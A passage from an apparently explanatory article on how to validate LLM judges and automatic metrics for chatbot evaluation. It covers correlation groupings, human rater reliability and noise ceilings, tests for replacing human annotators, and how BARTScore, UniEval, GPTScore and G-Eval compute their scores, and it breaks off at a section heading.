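global r = (g² − 1) / (g² + 1)

With the current gap of three points, r is 0.8. It falls to 0.6 with a gap of two points and to 0 with a gap of one, even though the judge orders each chatbot's replies equally badly in all three cases. A researcher could therefore raise a judge's global correlation just by adding a very bad chatbot to the test set.

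Real evaluators show a similar pattern. Gao and colleagues give averages over 30 sets of ratings, most of them not from dialogue. BLEU had a system-level correlation of 0.52, a global one of 0.21 and an item-level one of −0.01. Its modest global correlation therefore came almost entirely from differences between systems, and it didn't help identify one system's better outputs. GPT-4 Turbo, giving a single score from 1 to 5, had correlations of 0.92, 0.51 and 0.31 at the same three levels. Because the grouping alone can change a judge's correlation this much, one judge's system-level 0.92 can't be fairly compared with another's item-level 0.31.

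The same name can refer to different groupings. Gao and colleagues note that a yearly competition for translation metrics used three different groupings under the heading "segment level" in 2022, but only one in 2021 and 2023. They also found papers that did not clearly describe their grouping. A "turn-level correlation" on Topical-Chat could be global, input-level or item-level.

### Conversations that have no counterpart

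Topical-Chat suits all four formulas because every system answered the same 60 openings. In the 124 FED conversations, the systems didn't all reply to the same context, because what the person typed next depended on what the system had just said.

No two systems had the same conversation, so each "input" has only one human score and one judge score, and an input-level correlation can't be computed from a single pair. A researcher can still compute an item-level correlation separately for Meena's conversations, Mitsuku's and those between people, then average the three results.

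A system-level correlation is also possible, but it would compare average scores for only three systems. Without ties, Spearman's ρ could then only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and an evaluator that ranked the systems at random would have a one-in-six chance of scoring 1.

The remaining option is to pool all 124 conversations. The pooled correlation partly measures how well an evaluator separates Mitsuku, whose dialogues averaged 3.10, from Meena and the humans, whose averages were both above 4. Reporting the item-level figure as well would show whether the evaluator can also tell one Meena conversation from another.

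### Which grouping gives the steadiest results

Gao and colleagues compared twelve measures, combining each of the four groupings with r, ρ and τ-b. They applied these measures to 14 older metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, and to 18 LLM judges. The judges used three OpenAI models, each with three rating scales and two ways of sampling answers. Besides the USR dialogue ratings, the six collections covered summarisation, translation, story writing and turning data into text.

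The first test was discriminative power, the average p-value described in the previous section, where lower is better. The second was ranking stability, where higher is better. The researchers split the inputs into random halves, ranked the 32 evaluators on each half, and computed Kendall's τ between the two rankings, averaged over 1,000 splits.

| Grouping | Average p-value, r | Average p-value, ρ | Stability, r | Stability, ρ |
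|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.774 | 0.770 |
| Input level | 0.128 | 0.150 | 0.768 | 0.738 |
| Item level | 0.168 | 0.180 | 0.653 | 0.643 |
| System level | 0.136 | 0.339 | 0.698 | 0.485 |

Global Pearson came first on both tests, though it only narrowly beat input-level Pearson on stability. Gao and colleagues rank system-level grouping last overall, but with Pearson's r it beats item-level grouping on both tests in the table.

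Rank correlations are unstable at system level because there are so few systems to rank. For overall quality on Topical-Chat, the stability of system-level Spearman was only 0.09, compared with 0.72 for system-level Pearson and 0.82 for global Spearman. Three of the machine settings had human averages of 2.29, 2.39 and 2.40, so using a different half of the openings could easily change their order. The same problem affects the system-level Spearman correlation of 1.0 that Mehri and Eskenazi report for USR on Topical-Chat, where USR's correlation on single replies was 0.42. A correlation of 1.0 takes luck, because even the settings at 2.39 and 2.40 must be in the right order.

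Gao and colleagues' third test examined the number of different values a final score can take, which rises when researchers average several sampled answers. The researchers had expected finer scores to improve agreement, but system-level correlations hardly changed as this number grew, probably because a system's average already smooths out the coarse scores of many outputs. Someone who only wants to rank chatbots may therefore gain little from paying for ten answers per reply.

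None of this settles which grouping to use. The first two tests measure how reliably a correlation separates evaluators, but a correlation can be reliably higher for an evaluator that is wrong for the job. Suppose a second judge scores A's two replies 3 and 5 and B's 2 and 4. Its global ρ is 0, compared with 0.6 for the first judge, but it ranks each chatbot's own replies correctly, so it is better at finding B's weaker replies.

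The grouping should follow from the use:

- To pick the best of several replies to the same message, use input level.
- To find the worst replies or conversations of one chatbot, use item level.
- To choose between chatbots, use system level, with as many chatbots as possible.
- To rank replies from many chatbots in a single list, use global.

Gao and colleagues say that the right measure depends on the situation and the aim of the research. Global Pearson was not always the most stable measure. For "uses knowledge" on Persona-Chat, its stability was −0.08, so the ranking of evaluators on one half of the data did not predict the ranking on the other. The stability of system-level Pearson was 0.61.

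### Mediocre grades, good rankings

A judge that often disagrees with people about single conversations can still rank chatbots well. King and Flanigan tested this with twelve systems, made by running four language models in each of three agent programs. People and the judge, Gemma 4 31B, rated the same 360 conversations, 30 per system, for naturalness and coherence on three-point scales.

On individual conversations, the quadratic weighted kappa was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. The researchers then checked how well the judge ordered pairs of systems. Of the 66 possible pairs among twelve systems, they kept only those whose human ratings differed significantly, which left 42 for naturalness and 51 for coherence. The judge ordered all 42 pairs correctly on naturalness and 43 of the 51 (84.3%) on coherence.

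The 84.3% is the judge's accuracy in comparing two systems' averages over 30 conversations each, not in comparing two individual conversations. It leaves out the 15 closest pairs of systems. That is reasonable, because people's ratings didn't establish a right order for them, but it makes the task easier. If the judge did no better than chance on those 15, its accuracy over all 66 pairs would be about 77%. Because of the judge's eight errors, someone using it to pick the most coherent system could have missed the one people rated highest. That system was GPT-5-mini with King and Flanigan's own agent program, which the judge put level with or below other agents.

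Averaging can produce good rankings of chatbots from mediocre grades of individual conversations. Suppose every conversation with chatbot B is 0.3 points better than every conversation with chatbot A, and the judge's errors are random and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the judge grades one conversation from each, it scores B higher 58% of the time. If its grades are averaged over 30 conversations from each, B scores higher 88% of the time, and with 100 conversations from each, 98% of the time.

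Bias doesn't average out in this way. If the same judge also overrates A's style by 0.4 points, it puts B ahead only 35% of the time with 30 conversations each and 24% with 100, so more data makes the wrong ranking more likely.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found both patterns in a study of five current judges. The judges compared pairs of replies in 4,000 single-turn exchanges from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. Han and Kim then ranked nine systems by the judges' verdicts and by the users' votes.

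| Judge | Kappa with users' votes | Kendall's τ between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

These kappas can't be compared directly with King and Flanigan's much higher ones, because they are unweighted, they rely on a single user's vote for each comparison, and the judges could declare a tie even though the researchers had removed all tied votes. One judge with a kappa of only 0.27 still had a τ of 0.89, which means it ranked 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the users did. GPT-6 Luna matched the users on only 21 pairs, perhaps partly because it ran with its reasoning turned off.

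Collecting more verdicts did not make Luna reliable. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of systems where users preferred one system at least 60% of the time. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably picked the users' favourite in 22 of them. Luna failed to do so in 16, even with the largest samples available, up to 100 verdicts per pair. It also favoured Anthropic's systems far more than users did, and averaging more verdicts does not remove that kind of error.

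Among the five judges, those with higher kappas also ranked systems better, so agreement on single replies can help in choosing a judge for ranking systems. The replies should come from real systems, though. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) compared ways of ranking judges, including the use of two sets of answer pairs from the LLMBar benchmark, one natural and one adversarial. The ranking from the natural pairs was closer to that from a system-level test than the ranking from the adversarial pairs, whose answers did not come from real systems.

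The hardest case is choosing between two good chatbots, or between two versions of the same one. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which concerns search engines, called it an open question whether LLM judges can reliably detect small but meaningful differences between strong systems. A high system-level correlation across a mix of good and bad systems doesn't answer that question. A developer with two close candidates needs enough human ratings of conversations with both to show which one people prefer.

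## Human ratings as the standard

Testing a judge against human ratings assumes that the average rating is the correct score. The usual justification is that each rating combines a judgment shared by all the raters with an individual error, and that averaging cancels the errors. How well this works depends on how much the raters agree and what they agree about.

### Agreement between raters

Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's α:

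α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the set. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference between the two ratings. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, α works with any number of raters and doesn't require every rater to rate every item.

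Three people scoring the replies about star signs from the first section might give 1, 2 and 2 to the Venus remark, 1, 1 and 1 to the reply about 1975, and 3, 3 and 4 to the horoscope reply. The squared difference averages 0.44 between two ratings of the same reply and 2.5 between any two of the nine ratings (Dₑ), so α is 1 − 0.44/2.5, or about 0.82. If the replies had been closer in quality, Dₑ would have been smaller, and the same disagreements would have produced a lower α.

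This makes α hard to interpret when most items deserve the same score. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), three trained people rated 5,364 answers from language models on several aspects. All three agreed 81% of the time, but α averaged only 0.28 because the scores were heavily skewed. Neither number shows whether the raters were careful, since people who gave every answer top marks would always agree. Two other checks in the study are more informative. The researchers removed raters who repeatedly failed to mark down deliberately damaged answers, and they had a more experienced team rate 210 of the answers again. The first team's scores matched the experienced team's 91% of the time on average.

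Another measure is the correlation between one rater's scores and the average of the other raters' scores. It is the closest human equivalent of an LLM judge's correlation with the average human rating, because neither the rater's scores nor the judge's are included in the average.

### The correlation ceiling

Even a perfect judge can't correlate perfectly with noisy ratings. Let T be the variance of the shared judgment across items, and E the variance of one rater's errors. The reliability of a single rater is:

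R₁ = T / (T + E)

This is also the correlation to expect between two raters. Averaging k raters divides the error variance by k, which gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

Rₖ = T / (T + E/k) = kR₁ / [1 + (k − 1)R₁]

Rₖ is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels of k raters. Both averages contain errors. A perfect judge makes none, so its correlation with one panel's average is higher:

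correlation ceiling = √Rₖ

If single-rater reliability is 0.5 and three people rate each item, R₃ is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and the ceiling is √0.75, or about 0.87. The next table shows how these values change with the number of raters. Its last column is for a judge whose correlation with the shared judgment itself is 0.75.

| Raters per item | Reliability of the average | Ceiling | Measured correlation of the same judge |
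|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

An LLM judge can agree with human ratings better than a typical rater does and still make many errors of its own. If single-rater reliability is 0.5, one person's scores correlate at about 0.58 with the average of two other raters' scores. A perfect judge's scores would correlate with that average at 0.82, the ceiling for any judge.

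### Whether to correct for noise

Dividing a measured correlation by the ceiling estimates the judge's correlation with noise-free ratings. In the example with three raters, 0.65 / 0.87 gives back 0.75.

The main argument for this correction is that it makes results from different rating sets easier to compare. Without it, the judge in the table seems to improve from 0.53 to 0.72 just because researchers hired more raters. The correction can also show that noisy ratings did not cause a poor result. For example, two halves of Liu and colleagues' raters correlated at 0.95. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this implies a reliability of about 0.97 for the whole group, which puts the ceiling at about 0.99. The correction would therefore barely change BLEU-2's correlation of 0.36 on Twitter.

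The first argument against the correction is that it assumes raters' errors are independent. If every rater overrates long replies, the formula counts that bias as part of their shared judgment, and a judge with the same bias gets credit for it. Reliability also looks too high when raters influence one another or when researchers discard outlying ratings, as Mehri and Eskenazi did for FED. This makes the ceiling too high and the correction too small.

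With small samples, the corrected correlation can come out above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. For example, if a judge's correlation is 0.6 and the estimated reliability is 0.3, the corrected correlation is 1.10. The correction also doesn't help choose between two judges tested on the same ratings, because it divides both correlations by the same number.

Any corrected correlation should appear alongside the raw one, with the number of raters and their reliability. But even an accurate estimate of reliability only shows how consistent the raters are, and they might be consistent about something other than the quality the researchers wanted to measure.

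### Experts and crowdworkers on the same summaries

In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared a judge separately with two panels of human raters from SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries made by 16 systems from the same 100 articles. One panel had three experts and the other had five crowdworkers, and both rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four aspects. SummEval's creators had already reported almost no correlation between the two panels.

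The main judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. Narayanan averaged the scores from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, rather than taking a single answer. All correlations below are Pearson's r.

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 |
| Judge and crowdworkers | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
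| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.613 |
| Ceiling for experts | 0.890 | 0.982 | 0.943 | 0.845 |
| Ceiling for crowdworkers | 0.911 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.907 |

The same judge scores correlate at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Both panels are reliable, so noise can't explain the gap. Correcting for noise raises the judge's correlation with the crowd on coherence only from 0.030 to 0.033. A weak judge can't explain the gap either, because the experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. Across six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

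Narayanan then calculated how much of the variation in each panel's ratings came from differences between systems. For the experts it was 18% to 34%, depending on the aspect. For the crowdworkers it was about 1%, no more than chance would produce. Differences between articles accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with about 6% by chance. So the crowdworkers agreed to some extent, but their ratings were useless for ranking the systems.

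It is unknown why the experts and crowdworkers differed. Both panels had the same instructions, but the experts rated twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously. SummEval reports that the experts' agreement (α) rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds, so their reliability may be partly due to conformity. Narayanan doesn't claim that either panel is right, and warns against concluding that crowdworkers are poor raters.

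A mix-up in the data could produce the same pattern. If the crowd's scores were matched to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another, and their ratings would still differ between articles but not between systems. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but Narayanan's main statistical check would not have detected it. That check was to reproduce published values of α, which doesn't depend on which summary a set of scores belongs to.

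### Looking for the same gap in dialogue

SummEval contains summaries, and experts and crowdworkers may not disagree this much about conversations. Even so, its ratings show that a correlation means little without a description of the raters. Dialogue researchers rated Topical-Chat, and crowdworkers rated FED. If a judge correlates better with one set of ratings than with the other, the reason could be the raters, the conversations or the rating instructions.

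FED's crowdworker ratings are somewhat reassuring because the scores for whole dialogues clearly separate Mitsuku, Meena and the humans, whereas the SummEval crowd's ratings didn't separate the summarisation systems. Experts might still disagree with the FED crowdworkers about individual conversations.

A direct test would require dialogues rated by both crowdworkers and experts. Narayanan checked 13 sets of human ratings and found that only SummEval allowed the full comparison for individual items. The closest dialogue set was DICES-350, in which crowdworkers and experts rated the safety of a chatbot's replies. All the replies came from one model, so the set can't show whether either group separates good systems from bad ones.

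Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared models with each DICES-350 panel. For the six models that most reliably gave usable answers, kappa ranged from −0.20 to 0.01 with the experts and from −0.22 to −0.02 with the crowdworkers. The models disagreed with both panels because they tended to answer "unsafe" or "unsure" rather than "safe", so the result can't be used to measure any gap between the panels.

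Across their other datasets, Bavaresco and colleagues found that every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts on graded scales, the opposite of Narayanan's result. But most of the experts and non-experts had rated different texts, often for different tasks. The expert sets included machine translations that the models judged badly, and the non-expert sets included easier questions about whether a line fits a conversation. Narayanan's comparison isolates the effect of the raters better because both groups rated the same texts, though it covers only one dataset.

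Users and outside raters can differ, as can experts and crowdworkers. As the previous section noted, average reply ratings can correlate with outsiders' scores for conversations but not with the users' own. A developer who wants satisfied users can't assume that outside raters provide the right standard.

### Uncertain raters and more than one right answer

When raters disagree about an item, the majority label or median score can be close to arbitrary. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can make a judge look better than it is. One test used MNLI, in which five people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Overall, agreement (α) was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the majority label and Claude 3 Sonnet, which made the judge seem as good as a person.

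The result looked different when items were grouped by how many people had chosen the majority label. On items where fewer than 80% chose it, α was 0.04 among the people and 0.37 between the majority label and the judge. On unanimous items, α was 1.00 among the people and 0.83 between their label and the judge.

Disagreement between human raters makes an LLM judge look better than it is. Suppose two people label a reply good or bad, and they disagree. A coin toss will always match one of them, even though they don't match each other. The more such replies a dataset contains, the better the coin's agreement with the raters looks next to their agreement with each other.

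The comparison is itself flawed, because choosing unanimous items forces the human α to be 1, though a sixth person might disagree on some of them. The human figure also measures agreement between individuals, while the judge's figure measures agreement with the majority label, which is less noisy. The more useful result is that Sonnet chose a different label from the majority on 11% of the unanimous items, since rater noise is a poor explanation for those errors.

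Elangovan and colleagues also used MT-Bench, in which people choose the better of two models' answers in a two-turn conversation. They kept comparisons with at least three human ratings and tested GPT-4's 2023 verdicts against the majority:

| Models compared | GPT-4 matched unanimous verdicts | GPT-4 matched 60–80% majorities |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5 | 22 of 26 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 | 8 of 14 | 16 of 21 |
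| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 10 of 11 | 11 of 20 |
| All three | 40 of 51 (78%) | 39 of 59 (66%) |

GPT-4 missed about one in five unanimous verdicts. These samples are small, but they show why studies should report results for items with clear agreement separately.

For subjective aspects, Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing the whole spread of ratings instead of one correct score. They group items by their median human score r, then compare the distribution of all the human ratings in each group, Pᵣ, with the distribution of the judge's ratings, Qᵣ:

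binned JSD = Σᵣ (nᵣ / n) · JS(Pᵣ, Qᵣ)

Here nᵣ is the number of items in the group, n is the total, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If half of people's ratings for a group of conversations are 4 and half are 5, and the judge always gives 4, JS is about 0.31. JS would be 0 if the judge also gave half 4s and half 5s, even if its 5s went to different conversations. This measure therefore needs a correlation or error measure beside it.

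A rater may find more than one score acceptable. The Venus remark might deserve a 2 or a 3 for interestingness, and a rater who must choose may pick 3 out of habit. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem, which they call rating indeterminacy, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Instead of choosing one score, raters can give a response set, marking every score they find defensible.

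Forcing raters to choose one score when more than one is defensible can change which judge appears better. Suppose six replies deserve either a 2 or a 3, and raters forced to choose always pick 3. Four more replies deserve only a 1. Judge A gives the first six a 2 and the other four a 1, so all its scores are defensible, but only four match the raters' choices. Judge B gives every reply a 3 and matches six of the raters' choices, so it scores higher on the usual comparison even though it overrates all four bad replies.

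In the March 2025 version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues report that the judge chosen by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by methods that allow for more than one reasonable rating. Researchers would need new ratings to build response sets, which record every score a rater considers reasonable, for FED or Topical-Chat, because the original raters gave only one score per aspect.

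### Tests for replacing a human rater

A correlation doesn't show whether a judge is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test that needs at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, check whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters.
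2. Compute the share of items on which the judge is at least as close, and the share on which the rater is at least as close.
3. The judge beats the rater if its share is significantly larger than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance reflects the money an LLM saves, so Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They tested six LLMs from 2024 on ten datasets, and at least one LLM passed with some prompt on every dataset except the MT-Bench conversations. There, none of the six beat any of the three experts in the main test.

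That failure is less serious than it sounds. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of the MT-Bench comparisons, while pairs of experts agreed with each other on 66%. The set had only 120 comparisons with about two ratings each, so leaving out one expert usually left only one other expert's rating as the standard.

The result also depends heavily on the allowance, ε. Almost every LLM passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost all failed when it was below 0.05. Skewed scores can also let a weak judge pass. People gave 89% of SummEval summaries a 5 for consistency, and Mistral-7B passed on that aspect because it also gave mostly 5s, although its overall correlation with the experts on SummEval was 0.12.

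Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapt the idea to sets in which different people rate different items. They repeatedly draw three human ratings per item, replace one with the judge's and recompute α. With three ratings per item and their default settings, the judge passes if they can be 95% confident that:

α with the judge > α among people − 0.1 × (1 − α among people)

Researchers tested 18 LLMs as judges, including current ones, on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations with one standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each judge.

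On DICES-350, four judges passed with their best prompts: Gemini 3.1 Pro, two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and the open model Gemma 3 12B. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within 13 groups of raters, defined by age, education, gender and race. Gemma passed in every group, but the other three failed among Latinx raters. A judge that is an acceptable substitute for an average rater can therefore still be a poor substitute for raters in a particular group.

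This test makes a larger allowance when the human raters agree less. In simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when the human α was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when α is at least 0.2. The α for DICES-350 is right at that limit. The test also cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the raters.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, use a stricter rule. A judge must first have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of three experts. The researchers then compare its average kappa with the three experts to the kappas between the experts:

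z = (judge's average kappa − average kappa between experts) / standard deviation of the kappas between experts

They call a judge human-like if z is between −1 and 1, and super-consistent if it is above 1. Of 54 LLMs, 36 passed the first step. In the second, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent, and all 27 counted as passing.

These LLMs were checking answers to factual questions against reference answers, which is easier to agree on than dialogue quality, and the average kappa between experts was 0.80. With three raters and a single-rater reliability below about 0.37, the ceiling on a judge's agreement with the human ratings falls below 0.80, so even a perfect judge of dialogue would usually fail the first step.

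The second step is fragile because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of experts. Qwen2.5-32B passed with a kappa of 0.753 and a z of −0.96, while Mixtral-8x7B failed with a slightly higher kappa of 0.754 and a z of −1.31. Resembling a human rater is also a questionable goal. If single-rater reliability is 0.5, two people's scores correlate at 0.5, but a perfect judge's scores correlate with each person's at 0.71, so a very accurate judge should look unusually consistent. Han and colleagues leave open whether their four super-consistent judges are more reliable than people or just oversimplify.

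Bavaresco and colleagues' benchmark, JUDGE-BENCH, has no pass mark. It compares each model with an estimated upper bound, the average correlation between single human ratings and the combined rating. These are the Spearman results for its four dialogue tasks with graded scales:

| Ratings | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Upper bound | α among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, plausibility of a reply | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
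| Switchboard, plausibility of a reply | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Persona-Chat, four aspects | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Topical-Chat, four aspects | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

In 2024, both models were much better at recognising a plausible reply than at grading its quality. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking an LLM judge against human ratings for each new task.

Their upper bound is not a real limit, because the combined rating includes the single rating it is compared with. A perfect judge could exceed the bound, and GPT-4o did on a set of recipes, scoring 0.78 against a bound of 0.65. The overlap also makes noisy ratings look better than they are. If three people rated at random, each person's scores would still correlate at about 0.58 with the average of all three, so the bound of 0.56 for Topical-Chat is no evidence that its raters agreed at all.

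Other evidence suggests that they did. In the full Topical-Chat set, human replies scored far above machine replies, and even the overlap metric METEOR correlated clearly with overall quality. JUDGE-BENCH lists only 60 Topical-Chat items, while the full set has 360 replies. If JUDGE-BENCH used one reply per conversation, a narrower range of quality could explain both the low α and the models' weak correlations.

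## How BARTScore, UniEval, GPTScore and G-Eval produce their scores

Evaluators built on language models score a reply in one of two ways. BARTScore and GPTScore use the probability that a model would generate the reply. UniEval, G-Eval and LLM-Eval give a model a question about the reply and use its answer.

### Scoring a reply by its probability

BARTScore is named after BART, a language model that reads one text and writes another. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, reasoned that a good text should be easy to generate from its source. Their program gives BART the source x, then looks up the probability BART assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the text y, given the tokens before it. For a text of m tokens:

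BARTScore = (1/m) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x)

Suppose a reply has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.61, −2.30 and −3.00, and the score is the average, −1.90. Scores are never above zero, and higher is better.

Yuan and colleagues write the formula as a weighted sum with the same weight for every token. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes it as the average shown here. The distinction matters when replies differ in length. A reply twice as long, with equally probable tokens, would have the same average of −1.90, but its sum would be −15.2 instead of −7.6.

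BARTScore's formula has no input for the aspect being rated, so a user can only choose which text goes in as x and which as y. Yuan and colleagues suggest scoring from the source to the text for coherence, fluency and factual accuracy, and from the text to a human reference to measure how much of the reference it covers. Coherence and fluency therefore get the same score. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used BARTScore this way on the SummEval summaries. Its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.448 for coherence and 0.356 for fluency. Because the BARTScore values were the same for both aspects, the difference comes entirely from the human ratings.

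Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, kept the idea but put the aspect into the prompt:

GPTScore = Σₜ wₜ log p(hₜ | h₁…hₜ₋₁, T(d, a, S))

Here h is the text to score, d describes the task, a defines the aspect, S is the context, and T is a template that combines them. The weights wₜ are again equal. To score a summary's fluency, GPTScore prompts the model to generate "a fluent and grammatical summary" of the article, then computes how probable the actual summary is as a continuation, without asking the model for a rating.

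Fu and colleagues tested 19 models, from 80 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-003 on human feedback, yet in most settings it did worse than the older text-davinci-001. So a model that follows instructions better doesn't necessarily assign more useful probabilities.

Probability is a flawed measure of conversation quality because "I don't know" is a likely response to almost anything but seldom a good one, while a surprising fact is unlikely by definition. Yuan and colleagues tested BARTScore on translations, summaries and descriptions of data, but not on dialogue. Fu and colleagues tested GPTScore on dialogue using FED, which the next section covers.

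For Topical-Chat, the closest evidence comes from *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024), which compared perplexity with prompting. Perplexity is e raised to minus the average log-probability, so with the same model and input it ranks replies as BARTScore's formula would, except that lower is better. Its average Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.189, against 0.421 for a bare request to rate the reply's quality. Part of that gap may come from the GPT models, which could be prompted but not scored by perplexity. But on groundedness, the same four open models reached only 0.01 to 0.11 with perplexity, against 0.15 to 0.30 with the bare request. Perplexity did better on the fluency of summaries, with 0.430 against 0.310. It seems to work for judging whether prose is well formed, but not whether a reply uses a particular fact.

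### UniEval's yes-or-no question

UniEval, the evaluator that Zhong and colleagues introduced, is a version of Google's T5-large, a model with under a billion parameters. Its input is the reply, the conversation and a question about one aspect, such as whether the reply is coherent. The score compares the probabilities of two possible answers:

score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

Zhong and colleagues considered human ratings too expensive to collect for training, so they made 30,000 synthetic examples for each aspect. Half are texts from existing datasets, which they treat as good, and half are copies that a program has made worse on that aspect. For summaries, the program makes text incoherent by replacing a sentence with one from a similar summary, and disfluent by repeating, deleting or shuffling a run of words. UniEval learns to answer "no" to the damaged copies. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge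 that some of the labels are wrong, because deleting an unimportant phrase can leave a sentence fluent.

Before this stage, UniEval was trained on about 185,000 yes-or-no examples from related tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one statement follows from another. Without this earlier training, its average Spearman correlation with human ratings on Topical-Chat fell from 0.577 to 0.513.

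The order of training also mattered. When Zhong and colleagues trained on all four dialogue aspects at once, the average was 0.535. They reached 0.577 by training on coherence first, then naturalness, groundedness and engagingness, mixing in some examples from the earlier aspects at each step to keep the model from getting worse at them.

UniEval scores engagingness differently from the other dimensions, by scoring each sentence of the reply and adding up the scores. A reply with two fairly dull sentences, scored 0.5 and 0.6, gets 1.1, which is higher than a reply with a single lively sentence scored 0.9. This favors longer replies, which helps only if human raters also prefer them.

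### G-Eval's steps and weighted rating

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, used large general models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no further training. The method has four steps:

1. A person writes a description of the task and a definition of the aspect, with its scale.
2. The model receives this text followed by the words "Evaluation Steps" and writes a list of steps for the rating.
3. The model receives the description, its own steps, the conversation and the reply, followed by a form with a blank for the score.
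4. A program multiplies each possible score s by its probability and adds up the results.

score = Σ p(s) · s

G-Eval's prompt for engagingness in dialogue uses a scale from 1 to 3, where 1 means generic and dull, 2 means somewhat interesting, and 3 means very interesting or presenting an interesting fact. The evaluation steps are to read everything carefully, rate the reply, and briefly explain the rating. The last step contradicts the form at the end of the prompt, which is for scores only.

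The weighting addresses two problems that Liu, Iter and colleagues noticed, both of which produce ties. Models often gave most texts the same score, such as 3 out of 5, and they answered in whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. For GPT-3.5, the researchers could read the probability of each score directly. OpenAI didn't provide these probabilities for GPT-4 at the time, so the researchers sampled 20 answers and used the share giving each score as its probability, which is the same as averaging the 20 answers.

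### One reply through both formulas

The remark about the Soviet spacecraft and Venus in the first section ignores the question about star signs. Suppose UniEval's model is asked whether that reply is coherent and gives "yes" a probability of 0.12 and "no" 0.48, with the remaining 0.40 spread over other words. The score is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.48), or 0.20.

Suppose GPT-4 rates the same remark for coherence on a scale from 1 to 3, and its 20 answers are thirteen 1s, six 2s and one 3. G-Eval's score is:

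(13 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 1 × 3) / 20 = 1.4

That is a fifth of the way up the scale from 1 to 3, so the two evaluators agree here. If the answers for the nonsensical reply "Yeah, it was back in 1975" are eighteen 1s and two 2s, its weighted score is 1.1. Using only the most likely score would give both replies a 1, but the weighted score ranks the Venus remark higher, as the human raters did for overall quality.

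Sampling adds some noise to the score. With these proportions, the standard error of the 1.4 average is about 0.13, so another 20 answers could easily average 1.3 or 1.5. Two replies whose scores differ by 0.1 could therefore change order from one run to the next.

### LLM-Eval's single prompt

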